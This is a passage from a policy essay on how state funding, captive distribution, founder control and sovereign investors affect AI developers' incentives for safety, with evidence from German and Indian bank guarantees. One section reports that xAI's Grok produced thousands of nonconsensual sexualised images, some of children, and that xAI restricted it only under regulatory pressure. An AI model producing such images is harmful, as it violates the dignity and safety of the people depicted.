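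Computing support is harder to quantify. Johnson (2025) writes that the state builds computing centres, funds research and sets standards for evaluating models, while companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance are expected to turn breakthroughs into products. Cheap access to such a centre could help a laboratory a lot while chips are scarce. But Wang reports that many Chinese data centres have stood idle or run at 20% to 30% of capacity since 2023, so not all state construction has helped developers.

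Z.ai's accounts support the Committee's claim about losses. The company, a spin-off from Tsinghua University, lost 4.72 billion yuan in 2025 on revenue of 724 million yuan, according to The Standard's *China's Zhipu posts 132 percent rise in annual revenue on AI boom*. The accounts give less support to the idea that the state covers such losses. Z.ai raised HK$4.35 billion in its Hong Kong listing in January 2026, and Caixin's *Zhipu Seeks $2.2 Billion Shanghai Listing to Fuel AI Expansion* (2026) reports that it planned to raise another 15 billion yuan in Shanghai. Some buyers of those shares may be state funds, but ordinary shareholders can sell, and Rhodium thinks further expansion by Chinese AI firms probably depends on the stock market.

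State money also has a shorter horizon than it appears to. Guidance funds nominally invest for 15 to 20 years, but Wang, who interviewed investors and employees in China, found that the horizon is three to five years by the time the money reaches a company. National funds pass capital to regional funds, which pass it to private fund managers. Local officials change posts every three to five years and want results before they leave. More than 80% of Chinese venture and private-equity deals contain a redemption clause, which obliges the company to buy back the investor's stake with interest if it misses a target such as a listing date. In roughly two-thirds of cases the founder is personally liable and can lose personal savings if the company misses the target, which is close to the opposite of a soft budget constraint.

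### Competition among Chinese developers

Chinese developers also compete fiercely for customers, which further weakens the case for treating them as insulated. China had at least 130 large language models by mid-2023, and Wang estimates that the ensuing price war cut the cost of using one by more than 90%. Roughly 80,000 Chinese AI companies have dissolved or deregistered in the past two years. Similarly, the government let about 400 of 500 electric-car ventures close after it began to withdraw subsidies. It seems to want a strong industry without caring much which companies survive, so an individual developer can't count on rescue.

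Z.ai depends on its customers much more than it used to. In the first half of 2025, it earned 84.8% of its revenue by installing models on clients' own computers. A year later that share was 13.5%, and customers who pay by use supplied the other 86.5%, according to Huxiu's *营收涨4倍、亏损20亿，智谱还没证明自己* (2026). Z.ai's revenue in August 2026, multiplied by twelve, came to $1.6 billion. Customers who pay by use can leave quickly, and its rivals Alibaba, ByteDance and Moonshot are cutting prices, according to The Standard's *China's Zhipu AI revenue quintuples in first half, loss narrows*.

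A price war makes a developer anxious to keep its customers, but it also reduces the profit from each one. The invented safeguard shows how this might affect safety. If a serious incident drove away a fifth of Z.ai's customers for a year, the company would lose $320 million in revenue. Cutting the risk of that loss by three percentage points would be worth $9.6 million if all the lost revenue were lost profit, well above the safeguard's $5 million cost. But Z.ai keeps only 24.6% of what these customers pay after the direct costs of serving them. The lost profit would therefore be about $79 million, and the safeguard would be worth about $2.4 million, which is below its cost.

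Competition also directs spending. Z.ai's gross profit rose by about 160 million yuan between the first halves of 2025 and 2026, while its research and development spending rose by about 540 million. Some of that research may improve safety, but a rival's better or cheaper model threatens Z.ai's sales more directly than a neglected safeguard does. Chinese developers are therefore less insulated from commercial pressure than the House report suggests. That pressure comes from customers who, like those elsewhere, care mostly about price, quality and harm to themselves.

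### What the Chinese state can command

A government can influence a developer without owning it. Cheng and Lim (2025), in *Unpacking the State-Private Nexus in China’s AI Development Path*, used corporate documents, contracts and policies to examine the 15 companies that China named as "AI National Champions". State ownership averaged 6.17%, and ten of the companies, including Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and Tencent, had no state shareholding. The largest state stake was 41.6%, in the surveillance-camera maker Hikvision. The figures date from December 2024 and don't cover DeepSeek, Z.ai or Moonshot. Cheng and Lim describe the state as a non-controlling shareholder in the speech-technology firm iFlytek and the insurer Ping An, but elsewhere list both as controlled by state-backed shareholders.

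They find that the state gets influence in other ways:

- State-owned investors nominate directors. A subsidiary of the state-owned carrier China Mobile holds a minority stake in iFlytek and nominates a member of the board committee that advises on long-term strategy and research priorities.
- A state body buys a "golden share", often about 1% of a company, which comes with special rights such as a veto over investments or senior appointments. A fund controlled by China's internet regulator has bought small stakes in subsidiaries of Alibaba and Tencent.
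- Founders sit in national political bodies. The founders of Tencent, Baidu and JD.com have all held such posts.
- Local governments offer subsidies, tax relief and land to companies that follow national priorities.

Cheng and Lim conclude that companies mostly run themselves but adjust their plans to what they think the government wants. They accept that public documents don't reveal every channel of influence. Their account conflicts with the Committee's statement that Chinese developers increasingly "answer to Beijing". The conflict is perhaps smaller than it appears, because a founder who anticipates the government's wishes may publish the same model at the same time as one who obeys an order.

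The state's most important wish here is for openness. According to the Committee, China's State Council, the country's cabinet, has directed the construction of an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence". The Committee also cites researchers at a state academy, who describe combining cheap exports with products that are hard to switch away from as a way to create lasting dependence on Chinese technology. The directive is good evidence of a policy, and the researchers' description is weaker evidence of what officials intend, but neither proves that the government ordered any particular release.

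Chinese companies also have commercial reasons to publish weights. Wang argues that the crowded home market pushes them to look for customers abroad, as it did electric car makers, and that free models are a cheap way to become known there. If policy and profit both favour release, the government has little need to order it. Its power would become visible only if it wanted to hold back a model that the developer wanted to publish. So far, the Chinese government has reportedly only considered limits on foreign access.

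### A founder's money

DeepSeek long depended on neither customers nor the state. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, financed it with profits from High-Flyer, a quantitative hedge fund he also founded. DeepSeek's incentives differed from those under a soft budget constraint, even though another firm paid its bills. Managers lose little when a state covers the losses they cause, but DeepSeek's losses came out of a business that belonged largely to Liang. He could ignore outside investors' opinions, but mistakes still cost him money.

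A founder who funds the company can also decide alone what to release, whether out of caution, idealism or ambition. Jiang (2026) reports in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* that DeepSeek's founder, Liang, repeatedly told prospective investors in May that the goal remained artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work. Liang kept control of the company by leading the funding round personally.

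DeepSeek has since taken money from private and state-owned Chinese companies. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* reports that the company's registration records of November 2026 include Tencent, the battery maker CATL, and the state-owned carriers China Mobile and China Telecom. The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding* reports that powerful state-backed institutions also took part. The round raised about 105.5 billion yuan, more than the entire National AI Industry Investment Fund.

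The new investors hold 17.3% of DeepSeek through a shared investment vehicle. China Mobile paid about 8 billion yuan, or about 7.7% of the money, so it owns roughly 1.3% of DeepSeek (7.7% of 17.3%). That stake can't outvote Liang, and China Mobile invested alongside private companies that expect a return. DeepSeek is now state-backed to a small extent, but its shareholder list doesn't make it state-directed. The investment also gives many powerful companies a reason to keep DeepSeek alive.

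### Laboratories that states created

Elsewhere, governments have set up their own developers or organised national programmes to produce them. This involvement goes well beyond the minority stakes that Gulf sovereign funds hold in private American laboratories. In the United Arab Emirates, Abu Dhabi has the Technology Innovation Institute (TII), a government research institute that makes the Falcon models, and G42, a technology group whose shareholders include Microsoft. Saudi Arabia launched HUMAIN in May 2025 to build data centres and Arabic-language models. South Korea began a competition in August 2025 in which five teams of companies set out to build national models with government help.

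| Developer | Who pays | Who decides on release | Published safety policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| TII | Abu Dhabi's government | The institute, which answers to a government research council | Signed the Seoul commitments of 2024; its licences prohibit some harmful uses |
| G42 | State and private shareholders | The company, whose chairman is the UAE's national security adviser | Signed the Seoul commitments; published a frontier safety framework in February 2025 |
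| HUMAIN | Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund | The company, whose chairman is the Saudi crown prince | Founded a year after the Seoul commitments |
| South Korean teams | The companies, with computing and data from the government | Each company, though the programme encourages open release | Differs by company; Naver published a safety framework in 2024 |

In the Seoul commitments, made at a summit in May 2024, 16 companies, including Z.ai, voluntarily promised to publish how they would judge severe risks, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep those risks below their own thresholds. G42's framework sets such thresholds for biological and cyber threats. Because G42 is so close to a government, its framework is some evidence that state connections don't always make a developer careless, but it doesn't show that the company would keep to those thresholds when a release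 matters to the state.

TII and HUMAIN have the softest budgets in the table. Neither needs to make a profit soon, and very senior officials have staked their reputations on success. Customers do little to restrain such developers, whose behavior depends almost entirely on what those officials want.

South Korea's programme shows that a state can fund developers without softening the constraint on them. The government compares the teams at intervals and stops supporting the weakest. In January 2026 it dropped two, NC AI and Naver Cloud. It ruled out Naver, despite the company's safety framework, because Naver's model used components of Alibaba's Qwen, which the government judged incompatible with a home-grown model. So far, the government has disciplined teams over performance and national origin.

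### Would a state take more care?

One view is that states make careless owners because they value other things, such as prestige and strategic advantage, more than safety. The Beijing Municipal Government's *'Global LLM First–Mover' Goes to Beijing* (2026) celebrates Z.ai's listing as a milestone that puts the city at the front of a global race. After saying this in public, the city would be embarrassed to delay the company's next model. A government that fears falling behind a rival may also accept a risk that an insurer would refuse. Individual officials have similar incentives, because an official who will change posts in three years can show a superior a new model or a factory, but not an accident that a safeguard prevented. Cheng and Lim also report that Chinese authorities relax the enforcement of some rules in strategic and emerging industries to leave room for experiment.

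The opposite view is that a state bears harm that a private developer can ignore, because a government must deal with the hospitals, banks and voters that an incident affects. A state that owned the developer in the earlier example, and cared about everyone affected, would count the full $150 million a year that the safeguard saved outsiders on average. It would buy the safeguard even at thirty times the price.

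Few states care equally about everyone affected, and anyone in the world can download an open-weight model. But even a state that counts only harm to its own people would have reason to buy the safeguard for $5 million if at least one-thirtieth of the harm fell on them. A state with a large population and a digital economy would probably meet that threshold, but a small one that publishes models mainly for users abroad might not.

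The argument is weaker when safety requires giving up something other than money. A government might pay $5 million for a filter but refuse to delay a model by six months if it thought the delay would give a rival a military advantage. It may also expect the worst harm to fall on that rival. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 can find flaws in software used worldwide, including in China, so China would share the damage from attacks. That gives its government some reason for caution, but the same abilities are useful to its security services.

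Even a state with good reasons for caution acts through particular offices. The manager of a state investment fund is responsible for returns and local jobs, while a regulator is responsible for preventing accidents. If the fund has a seat on a developer's board and the regulator doesn't, the state may show no more concern for the public as an owner than a private shareholder would. In the system Johnson describes, the state helps to build the industry and also sets the standards for judging its safety. Officials who have promoted a company then have a reason to want it to pass its safety tests, and a failed test embarrasses the government as well as the company.

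A government can order all the developers under its authority to stop training a dangerous model at the same time, and can pay their staff while they wait. Commercial pressure can't do this, and a private developer that stops on its own may lose its investors and customers to a rival. Whether a government would give that order depends more on whether the officials who fear an accident can overrule those who want the model than on how many shares it owns in the developers.

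## Do guaranteed users and patient investors shield private companies?

A private company can escape much commercial pressure without state help. It can put its AI into a product that people already use, pay for the AI with profits from another business, or give its founders so many votes that other shareholders can't remove them. Google and Meta do all three, as does xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, although xAI has had much less spare profit.

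### Users who came for something else

Captive distribution works because people rarely leave a service over one feature. An average of 3.64 billion people a day used Facebook, Messenger, Instagram or WhatsApp in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates* (Veiga, 2026). Meta loses almost nothing when one of them dislikes its AI and ignores it, because that person still sees the advertisements. Meta would lose more if the person left the apps, but leaving would also cut them off from friends who stay.

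Meta's newest AI product is Muse, an agent that carries out tasks as well as answering questions. Meta launched it in August 2026, and by 21 October more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts, though some have probably not used it since. Meta's apps don't fully explain the number, since ChatGPT attracted hundreds of millions of users without a social network. Still, few start-ups could reach so many people so quickly.

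Ten million users are a tiny part of Meta's business. Its revenue for the quarter was $64.6 billion, or about $17.75 for each daily user. If a Muse account brought in the same amount again, Muse would earn

10 million × $17.75 = about $178 million a quarter

which is 0.3% of Meta's revenue. In the earlier invented example, an incident drove away 20% of a developer's revenue. An incident that drove away every Muse user would cost Meta 0.3%, as long as those people kept using its other apps.

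Meta would have much more to lose if Muse earned as much as the company hopes. Bell (2026) reports in *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta is 'entering a new phase' with Muse* that Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, expects Muse to bring in more revenue per user than the company's apps do. Even at the apps' present revenue per user, Muse would earn about $71 billion a year with a billion users. Captive distribution therefore protects Meta most while Muse is new and Meta knows least about its faults.

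Google can offer its Gemini models through its search engine, Chrome, Gmail and Android. In September 2025 an American judge barred it from making exclusive deals to distribute Gemini, but it can still promote Gemini in its own products. In China, Tencent offers its Yuanbao chatbot inside WeChat, which more than a billion people use for messages and payments. Anyone who quit WeChat because they disliked its chatbot would lose touch with colleagues and lose a common way of paying in shops, so Tencent's users would probably find it even harder to leave than Meta's would.

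### Profits from another business

A developer that depends on outside investors has to persuade them to keep waiting for a profit. Meta can fund the wait itself. It made a net profit of $9.86 billion in the third quarter, and 东方财富网's *Muse点燃AI增长新叙事* (2026) reports that Zuckerberg expects high profits from Muse only within several years. Google's parent company, Alphabet, made more than $100 billion in profit in 2024, mostly from advertising. Tencent can draw on income from games and advertising.

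In this kind of cross-subsidy, the company loses its own money, as DeepSeek's founder did. But an AI division's managers may still worry little about losing a few customers if they expect head office to cover their losses.

xAI has had less of this protection than its owner's wealth suggests. It now belongs to SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, along with the social network X. *SpaceX Files Its S-1* (2026) gives figures for each part of the combined business in 2025, when xAI was still a separate company. Subtracting capital spending from operating earnings (before interest, tax and depreciation) shows which parts had money to spare:

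| Business, 2025 | Operating earnings | Capital spending | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starlink (satellite internet) | $7.17 billion | $4.18 billion | $2.99 billion |
| Rockets | $0.65 billion | $3.83 billion | −$3.18 billion |
| AI (xAI and X) | −$1.24 billion | $12.73 billion | −$13.96 billion |

Starlink's surplus would not even have paid for the rockets, so outside investors and lenders had to finance xAI. In principle, this gave them a lot of power over it.

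AI revenue has grown quickly since then. It reached $7.56 billion in the third quarter of 2026, against capital spending of $16.44 billion, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX AI Segment Posts $7.56 Billion in Revenue, $16.44 Billion in Capex* (2026). Gerut (2026), in *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*, attributes the growth to Grok, the purchase of the coding platform Cursor, and leases of computing capacity, including reported deals with Anthropic and Google. A company that rents SpaceX's computers needs them to work but has little reason to care what pictures Grok makes. SpaceX can therefore gain large business customers without facing much more pressure over Grok.

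### Founders whom shareholders can't remove

Shareholders who think a company is reckless can normally vote out its directors, but SpaceX's shareholders can't. Musk held 85.1% of the votes before the company's stock-market listing, according to Morningstar's *SpaceX's IPO filing*, and SpaceX's *S-1/A* warns buyers that he alone can elect a majority of the board. SpaceX shareholders also have to take disputes to arbitration, so they can't bring class actions or go before a jury, according to Stacker. Zuckerberg holds roughly 60% of the votes at Meta, and Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together hold just over half at Alphabet. Tencent's founders don't hold a majority, though the Chinese state has other ways to influence the company.

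Unhappy shareholders can still sell, and if that lowers the share price, raising money becomes more expensive. A company that spends $14 billion a year more than it earns has to take that risk seriously, however many votes its founder has. A lower share price matters less to Meta because it can fund itself from advertising, although it would still reduce Zuckerberg's fortune and the value of the shares Meta gives its staff.

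Whether founder control makes a company safer depends on what the founders want. At Anthropic, a single share held by the seven co-founders carries 50.1% of the general vote, which elects three of the seven directors. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, elects the other four. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) presents the trust as a way to balance shareholders' interests against the company's public mission. This arrangement could help the company resist investors who want it to hurry, but *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Investors can do little if the founders change their minds.

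### What sovereign wealth funds own

Frontier laboratories have raised much of their recent money from sovereign wealth funds, which buy minority stakes on behalf of states. The most active is MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company founded by the state fund Mubadala and G42. Varghese's *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain* (2026) and Ya Libnan's *UAE's MGX raises one of the biggest AI funds ever* (2026) describe its investments. GIC, one of Singapore's two state investors, has announced its own investments (GIC, 2026). Zawya's *Qatar's QIA doubles down on Anthropic in $65bln funding round* covers the Qatar Investment Authority's investment.

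| Fund | Reported investments |
|---|---|
| MGX (Abu Dhabi) | Anthropic: co-led the $30 billion round of February 2026, joined the $65 billion round in May and bought more at the listing. OpenAI: co-led the $122 billion round of March 2026. xAI: joined the $20 billion round of January 2026, and has also invested in SpaceX |
| GIC (Singapore) | Anthropic: co-led the rounds of February and May 2026, after investing in an earlier $13 billion round |
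| Temasek (Singapore) | Anthropic: joined the May 2026 round |
| Qatar Investment Authority | Anthropic: joined the May 2026 round |

The stakes are small as a share of each company. The February round valued Anthropic at $380 billion, so the round's investors together got about 7.9%. MGX's holding showed a paper gain of about $20 billion after Anthropic's first day of trading in November. According to 界面's *Anthropic创纪录IPO助阿布扎比AI投资机构MGX浮盈200亿美元* (2026), this puts MGX among Anthropic's largest institutional investors, excluding founders and strategic shareholders. But the gain equals only about 2% of Anthropic's $965 billion valuation in May. By comparison, Amazon owns 14.6% and Google 13.4%, according to Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026).

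These stakes give investors few formal powers. Amazon's and Google's shares in Anthropic have no vote on general matters. Ordinary shares have one vote each, but the founders' special share outvotes all of them combined. At OpenAI a nonprofit foundation appoints the board, and at SpaceX Musk controls the board. But a large investor may negotiate private rights, such as access to information, that never become public.

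The investors' main power is to refuse the next request for money. OpenAI may be more exposed to this than Anthropic, which kept about $117 billion from its listing and the accompanying private share sale. *OpenAI is in talks with Abu Dhabi's MGX and BlackRock* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that OpenAI was seeking $30 billion from MGX and the asset manager BlackRock in October 2026. A month later, 头部财经's *阿联酋投资者将成OpenAI最大投资方，主权基金入场* (2026) predicted that investors from the United Arab Emirates would be the largest in the round, with SoftBank and others contributing only hundreds of millions of dollars. A laboratory that depends this heavily on one country's investors would find it hard to ignore a condition they set. However, OpenAI had named the price itself, which suggests that it did not expect to bargain much.

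### Is this money less demanding than venture capital?

A venture capital fund usually has to return its clients' money within about ten years, so it wants its companies to go public or be sold. A state can hold shares for decades. Abu Dhabi's MGX looks patient, since its latest investment in OpenAI was its fifth follow-on, but it also has clients to satisfy. *MGX AI fund hits $50bn as Abu Dhabi courts outsiders* (Dina, 2026) reports that Abu Dhabi relied on outside investors for the first time to raise MGX's new fund. These investors include pension funds (卜, *阿布扎比MGX募资500亿美元，加码AI基础设施投资*). When MGX's directors reviewed its holdings in October, they noted strong revenue growth at Anthropic and OpenAI, much as any other investor would have.

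MGX and G42 have the same chairman, the UAE's national security adviser. Abu Dhabi wants data centres, chips and a place in the AI industry as well as a financial return, so it may make demands that a venture capitalist wouldn't, without demanding anything more on safety. Venture capitalists aren't strict about safety either, because a few huge successes can pay for all their failures. Patient investors remove one reason to rush, since a developer that doesn't have to show a profit next year can afford to delay a model.

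MGX owns shares in three rival laboratories, so gains at some can offset its losses at another. Suppose, with invented figures, that it holds 2% of each. A scandal lowers one laboratory's value by $50 billion, but the other two gain $40 billion between them as customers switch. An investor with 2% of the first laboratory alone loses $1 billion, while MGX loses only $0.2 billion. If the scandal instead leads governments to restrict all three, and each falls by $50 billion, MGX loses $3 billion. Such an investor has little reason to punish ordinary carelessness at one laboratory, but a strong reason to prevent a disaster that would damage the whole industry.

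Sovereign funds have shown little sign of acting on that reason. MGX said its money would help Anthropic continue "investment in safety and interpretability research", but it was describing Anthropic's plans and did not present this as a condition. Several of Anthropic's suppliers also own shares in it and have contracts that govern when it can draw on their financing. Zinner cautions that having such rights doesn't show that any supplier has used them to pressure the company.

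The best-known use of investor influence at a frontier laboratory weakened outside control. In November 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, for not being consistently candid with it. Investors pressed for Altman's return, Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and the staff, and nearly all the employees threatened to leave. Altman was back within five days, and most of the directors who had voted for the dismissal left the board. The board had not accused Altman of neglecting safety, so the dispute wasn't a straightforward contest between safety and profit, but it showed that investors can act quickly when they think their money is at risk.

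### What made xAI restrict Grok?

At the start of 2026, users of X were asking Grok to undress women in photographs or put them in bikinis. Nolan (2026) reported that researchers had found Grok was producing thousands of nonconsensual sexualised images an hour. Some of the images showed children. Musk dismissed attempts to stop this as an "excuse for censorship", according to NYU Stern's *The Grok Nudify Controversy* (2026). xAI nevertheless restricted Grok twice within two weeks.

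| January 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Early January | xAI raises $20 billion from MGX and other investors |
| 9 January | xAI limits Grok's image tools on X to paying subscribers |
| 10–12 January | Indonesia and Malaysia block Grok; Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, opens an investigation |
| 14 January | California opens an investigation; 28 campaign groups ask Apple and Google to ban X and Grok from their app stores; late in the day, xAI stops Grok on X from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing |

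**Users** mostly made the problem worse. Grok produced so many of these images because people kept asking for them, and the women in the photographs weren't the customers xAI risked losing. A protest group's poster in London, which appears in Aaj English TV's *Musk's xAI curbs Grok image editing* (2026), called for a boycott of X, but there is no evidence that enough people left to worry the company. The restriction of 9 January may even have earned xAI money, because anyone who still wanted the images on X now had to subscribe. People who didn't want to pay could use the separate Grok app for free, according to Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026).

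Advertisers do not appear to have organised a withdrawal. Many large brands had already left X or cut their spending there after Musk bought it in 2022, so they had less leverage over it.

**Investors** had the most power in theory, because xAI was spending so much outside money. They supplied another $20 billion that month, and none of the large ones is known to have objected publicly. The affair didn't spoil SpaceX's listing in June either. 卜's article links to reports that individual investors applied for more than $100 billion of shares and that Saudi, Qatari and Kuwaiti state funds bought billions of dollars' worth.

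App stores could have seriously damaged xAI, because Apple and Google control how most people install apps. According to LexisNexis, the campaign groups' letters reached the two companies only on 14 January, the same day xAI announced the tighter restriction. Both companies kept the apps available, though they may have said more to xAI in private. Google was also in an awkward position, because removing Grok would have hurt a competitor to Gemini.

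Regulators acted before xAI made either change. Ofcom contacted X on 5 January and demanded an explanation by 9 January, the day xAI introduced the subscription requirement. xAI blocked the undressing of real people after the bans in Indonesia and Malaysia, Ofcom's formal investigation and California's announcement. Reuters' *Musk dealt blow over Grok deepfakes, but regulatory fight far from over* (2026) credits regulators with forcing xAI to act and calls it a rare win.

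Timing alone can't prove that regulators caused the changes, because public anger was growing at the same time and xAI's staff may have been embarrassed. But according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *xAI Moves to Rein in Grok After Backlash Over Explicit Images*, xAI also said it would block such images in places where making them is illegal. This suggests xAI was responding to the law, because a company worried mainly about its reputation would have had little reason to limit the block to those places.

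It is less clear that xAI feared a fine. Ofcom can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). xAI and X had $3.2 billion in combined revenue in 2025, so the maximum fine would be $320 million, or about nine days of their capital spending. The bans in Indonesia and Malaysia may have worried xAI more, because each removed a whole market at once and other countries could copy them.

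Regulators got only part of what they wanted. On 16 January, Tsimitakis (2026) wrote in *X Restricts AI Image Tools After EU Pressure Over Sexualised Deepfakes* that the feature was reportedly still available in other applications. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) described an investigation that found explicit AI-generated material still on Grok's platform. Ofcom (2026) was still issuing updates on its own investigation in October, nine months after opening it.

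### Courts and business customers

Captive users don't protect a company from lawsuits. In August 2026 Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement with 48 American states over the effects of social media on teenagers' mental health. Meta remained profitable in the third quarter, but a $9.89 billion charge for the settlement cut its earnings from $7.40 a share to $3.83. Meta also agreed to keep children under 13 off Facebook and Instagram and to put teenagers in age-appropriate accounts. The settlement cost more than fifty times the largest fine that Ofcom could impose on the 2025 revenue of xAI and X. State governments brought the case, so it is better evidence for legal restraint than for market discipline.

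Business customers put more commercial pressure on AI developers than individual users do. A bank that buys Gemini through Google's cloud service can ask for test results, write security terms into the contract and switch suppliers when the contract ends, without its employees having to give up a social network. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic has become a favourite of large companies partly because of its focus on safety, so a rival that wants those customers has a commercial reason to match that focus. Google has much more to lose in this market than when someone ignores an AI summary above their search results.

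This pressure may not reach the consumer product. For several days in January, xAI applied a stricter rule to Grok on X than to the Grok app, which shows how easily a company can set different safeguards for different users. A developer could likewise give banks a carefully monitored version of a model and leave a laxer one on its social network.

Agents such as Muse could also make consumers more demanding, at least about harm to themselves. An agent that sends the wrong message or buys the wrong thing harms its own user, who can stop using it without giving up WhatsApp. Meta would then lose the extra revenue it expects from Muse.

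## What happened to banks that the state shielded from market pressure?

Banks offer much better evidence than AI developers of what happens when a state shields a firm from market pressure. Governments have guaranteed banks' debts for decades and have sometimes withdrawn the guarantee, so economists can compare the same banks with and without it.

In theory, a state guarantee of a bank's debts has two opposite effects on how much risk the bank takes. Creditors who know the state will repay them have no reason to monitor the bank or charge it more for taking risks, so it takes more of them. But the guarantee also lets the bank borrow cheaply, which increases its expected future profits (their value is called the bank's franchise value) and gives it more to lose by failing. An AI developer has a similar reason for caution if it could lose valuable state support after an incident. Withdrawing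 a guarantee gives creditors a reason to monitor the bank but leaves the bank with less to lose, so theory alone can't predict whether the bank will become more careful.

### Germany withdraws a guarantee

Until 2001, German local governments guaranteed the debts of the savings banks they owned and had to keep them funded. A savings bank could not legally become insolvent, so its budget constraint was extremely soft. Private banks complained that this was an unfair subsidy, and in July 2001 Germany agreed with the European Commission to end the guarantees. The savings banks were not in crisis at the time, so later changes in their behaviour are easier to attribute to the loss of the guarantees.

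Gropp, Gruendl and Guettler (2012), in *The Impact of Public Guarantees on Bank Risk Taking*, examined 452 savings banks and 87,702 of their business customers between 1996 and 2006. They measured how risky each borrower was with a Z-score, which combines five ratios from the borrower's accounts:

Z = 0.717 × working capital/assets + 0.847 × retained earnings/assets + 3.107 × net profits/assets + 0.420 × net worth/liabilities + 0.998 × sales/assets

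A higher score means a safer borrower. After 2001 the average borrower's score was 7.7% higher, adjusted for local economic conditions and other differences. The average loan was 17.5% smaller, and borrowers paid 0.88 percentage points more interest even though they were safer. Scores rose by 0.49 among new customers but only 0.13 among existing ones, so the banks changed mainly by becoming choosier about new customers. The savings banks that had lent to the riskiest customers under the guarantee changed the most.

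Germany had a recession in 2002 and 2003, which could have made every bank more cautious, so Gropp and colleagues compared the savings banks with 877 other German banks that had never had the guarantee. They used figures for whole banks because they couldn't link those other banks to individual borrowers.

| Measure | Savings banks, before and after | Other banks, before and after |
|---|---|---|
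| Distance from insolvency (logarithm; higher is safer) | 3.18, then 3.68 | 4.26, then 3.62 |
| Volatility of return on assets | 0.23%, then 0.16% | 0.14%, then 0.29% |
| Customer deposits as a share of assets | 60.0%, then 62.8% | No change |
| Other debt as a share of assets | 35.8%, then 32.0% | No change |
| Bond yield above the risk-free rate | 0.45%, then 0.51% | 1.08%, then 1.06% |

The bond yields cover the twelve weeks on either side of the decision, and the other figures compare the six years before 2001 with the six years from 2001 onward.

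The savings banks became safer while other banks became riskier, so the recession can't explain the improvement. But some of the risk may only have moved to competitors, along with borrowers the savings banks rejected. The savings banks' share of business lending fell from 22% to 21%. The borrower data cover only savings banks' customers, so they don't show where rejected borrowers went.

Bond investors reacted quickly, but the extra cost was modest. The average savings bank had €1.8 billion in assets. If it had paid the higher yield on all its debt other than deposits, the cost would have been

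€1.8 billion × 32% × 0.06% = about €346,000 a year

or roughly 3% of its pre-tax profit. The cost may have risen later, but managers perhaps cared more that their bank could now fail. The banks also replaced some of their bonds with deposits, which deposit insurance still covered. Gropp and colleagues interpret this as a response to stricter creditors. It was also a way to avoid them, since insured depositors have little to lose.

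### Why did another study find the opposite?

In *Abolishing Public Guarantees in the Absence of Market Discipline*, Körner and Schnabel (2013) studied the same decision and concluded that it made savings banks take more risk. They agree that the banks' funding costs rose, but disagree that creditors had begun to judge each bank by its riskiness. In their account, the increase spread from the Landesbanken, large regional banks that lost the same guarantee and are owned by the federal states and the savings banks. Higher costs reduced the savings banks' franchise value (the value of their expected future profits), so they had less to lose and took more risk.

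The Landesbanken became less careful. *Government Guarantees and Bank Risk Taking Incentives* (Fischer, Hainz and colleagues, 2014) found that they began lending to riskier companies than other banks did, and at lower interest rates. Those that expected the largest cuts in their credit ratings changed the most. The timing of the reform helps explain this. The Landesbanken knew in 2001 that borrowing would become more expensive, but they could issue guaranteed debt until July 2005. Their franchise value (the future profits they would lose if they failed) fell at once, while their creditors had no reason to pay closer attention for another four years. During those years the Landesbanken borrowed heavily and expanded in the market for short-term debt that financed purchases of mortgage-backed securities. Seven of them sponsored 8.4% of that market worldwide in 2006. Fischer and colleagues conclude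 that governments shouldn't allow long transition periods when they end guarantees.

This fits with safer lending at the savings banks, which were small and raised most of their money from depositors. The Landesbanken depended on bonds and were large enough to hope for a rescue even without a formal guarantee. The two studies of the savings banks are harder to reconcile. Gropp and colleagues compare all savings banks with other banks, before and after the decision. Körner and Schnabel, as Fischer and colleagues describe their work, compare savings banks according to how far their Landesbank's rating fell. Gropp and colleagues also found safer borrowers where the Landesbank had suffered a larger downgrade, which counts against the possibility that savings banks became safer on average but less so where their Landesbank was in the most trouble.

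The evidence that savings banks became safer on average is fairly strong, since it appears both in their borrowers' accounts and in the comparison with other banks. The evidence that watchful creditors caused the change is weaker, and a study of depositors gives another reason to doubt it. Arnold, Größl and Koziol (2015), in *Market discipline across bank governance models*, followed 144 German banks from 2003 to 2012. They checked whether, when a bank became riskier, depositors demanded more interest, saved less with it or moved their money into accounts that allowed instant withdrawal.

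In normal times savings-bank depositors did none of these things, although customers of commercial and cooperative banks reacted when their bank's capital fell. Arnold and colleagues suggest that savings-bank depositors still believed the local government would pay. These depositors did react between August 2007 and September 2008, when the Landesbanken's troubles were in the news, but almost stopped after the federal government guaranteed all deposits that autumn. People can therefore still expect a government to rescue a bank after it repeals its guarantee. The depositors' reaction also shows that customers who rarely leave a firm may start to react once they fear losing their own money.

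### How riskier state banks fared in India

The Indian government explicitly guarantees the banks it nationalised. *State Ownership and Systemic Risk* (Acharya and Kulkarni, 2010) compares these banks with private financial firms during the financial crisis of 2007–09. It measures each firm's exposure to a crisis by its average share price fall on the worst 5% of trading days in 2007. The state banks were riskier by this measure, with an average fall of 4.34% against 3.58% for the private firms. But their shares fell less in the crisis itself, by 59.8% against 72.4%.

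Private firms' share returns during the crisis were about 4.4 points lower for each additional percentage point of risk in 2007. Among state banks, the riskier ones did slightly better than the safer ones, though this difference could be due to chance unless one excludes IDBI, an unusual bank.

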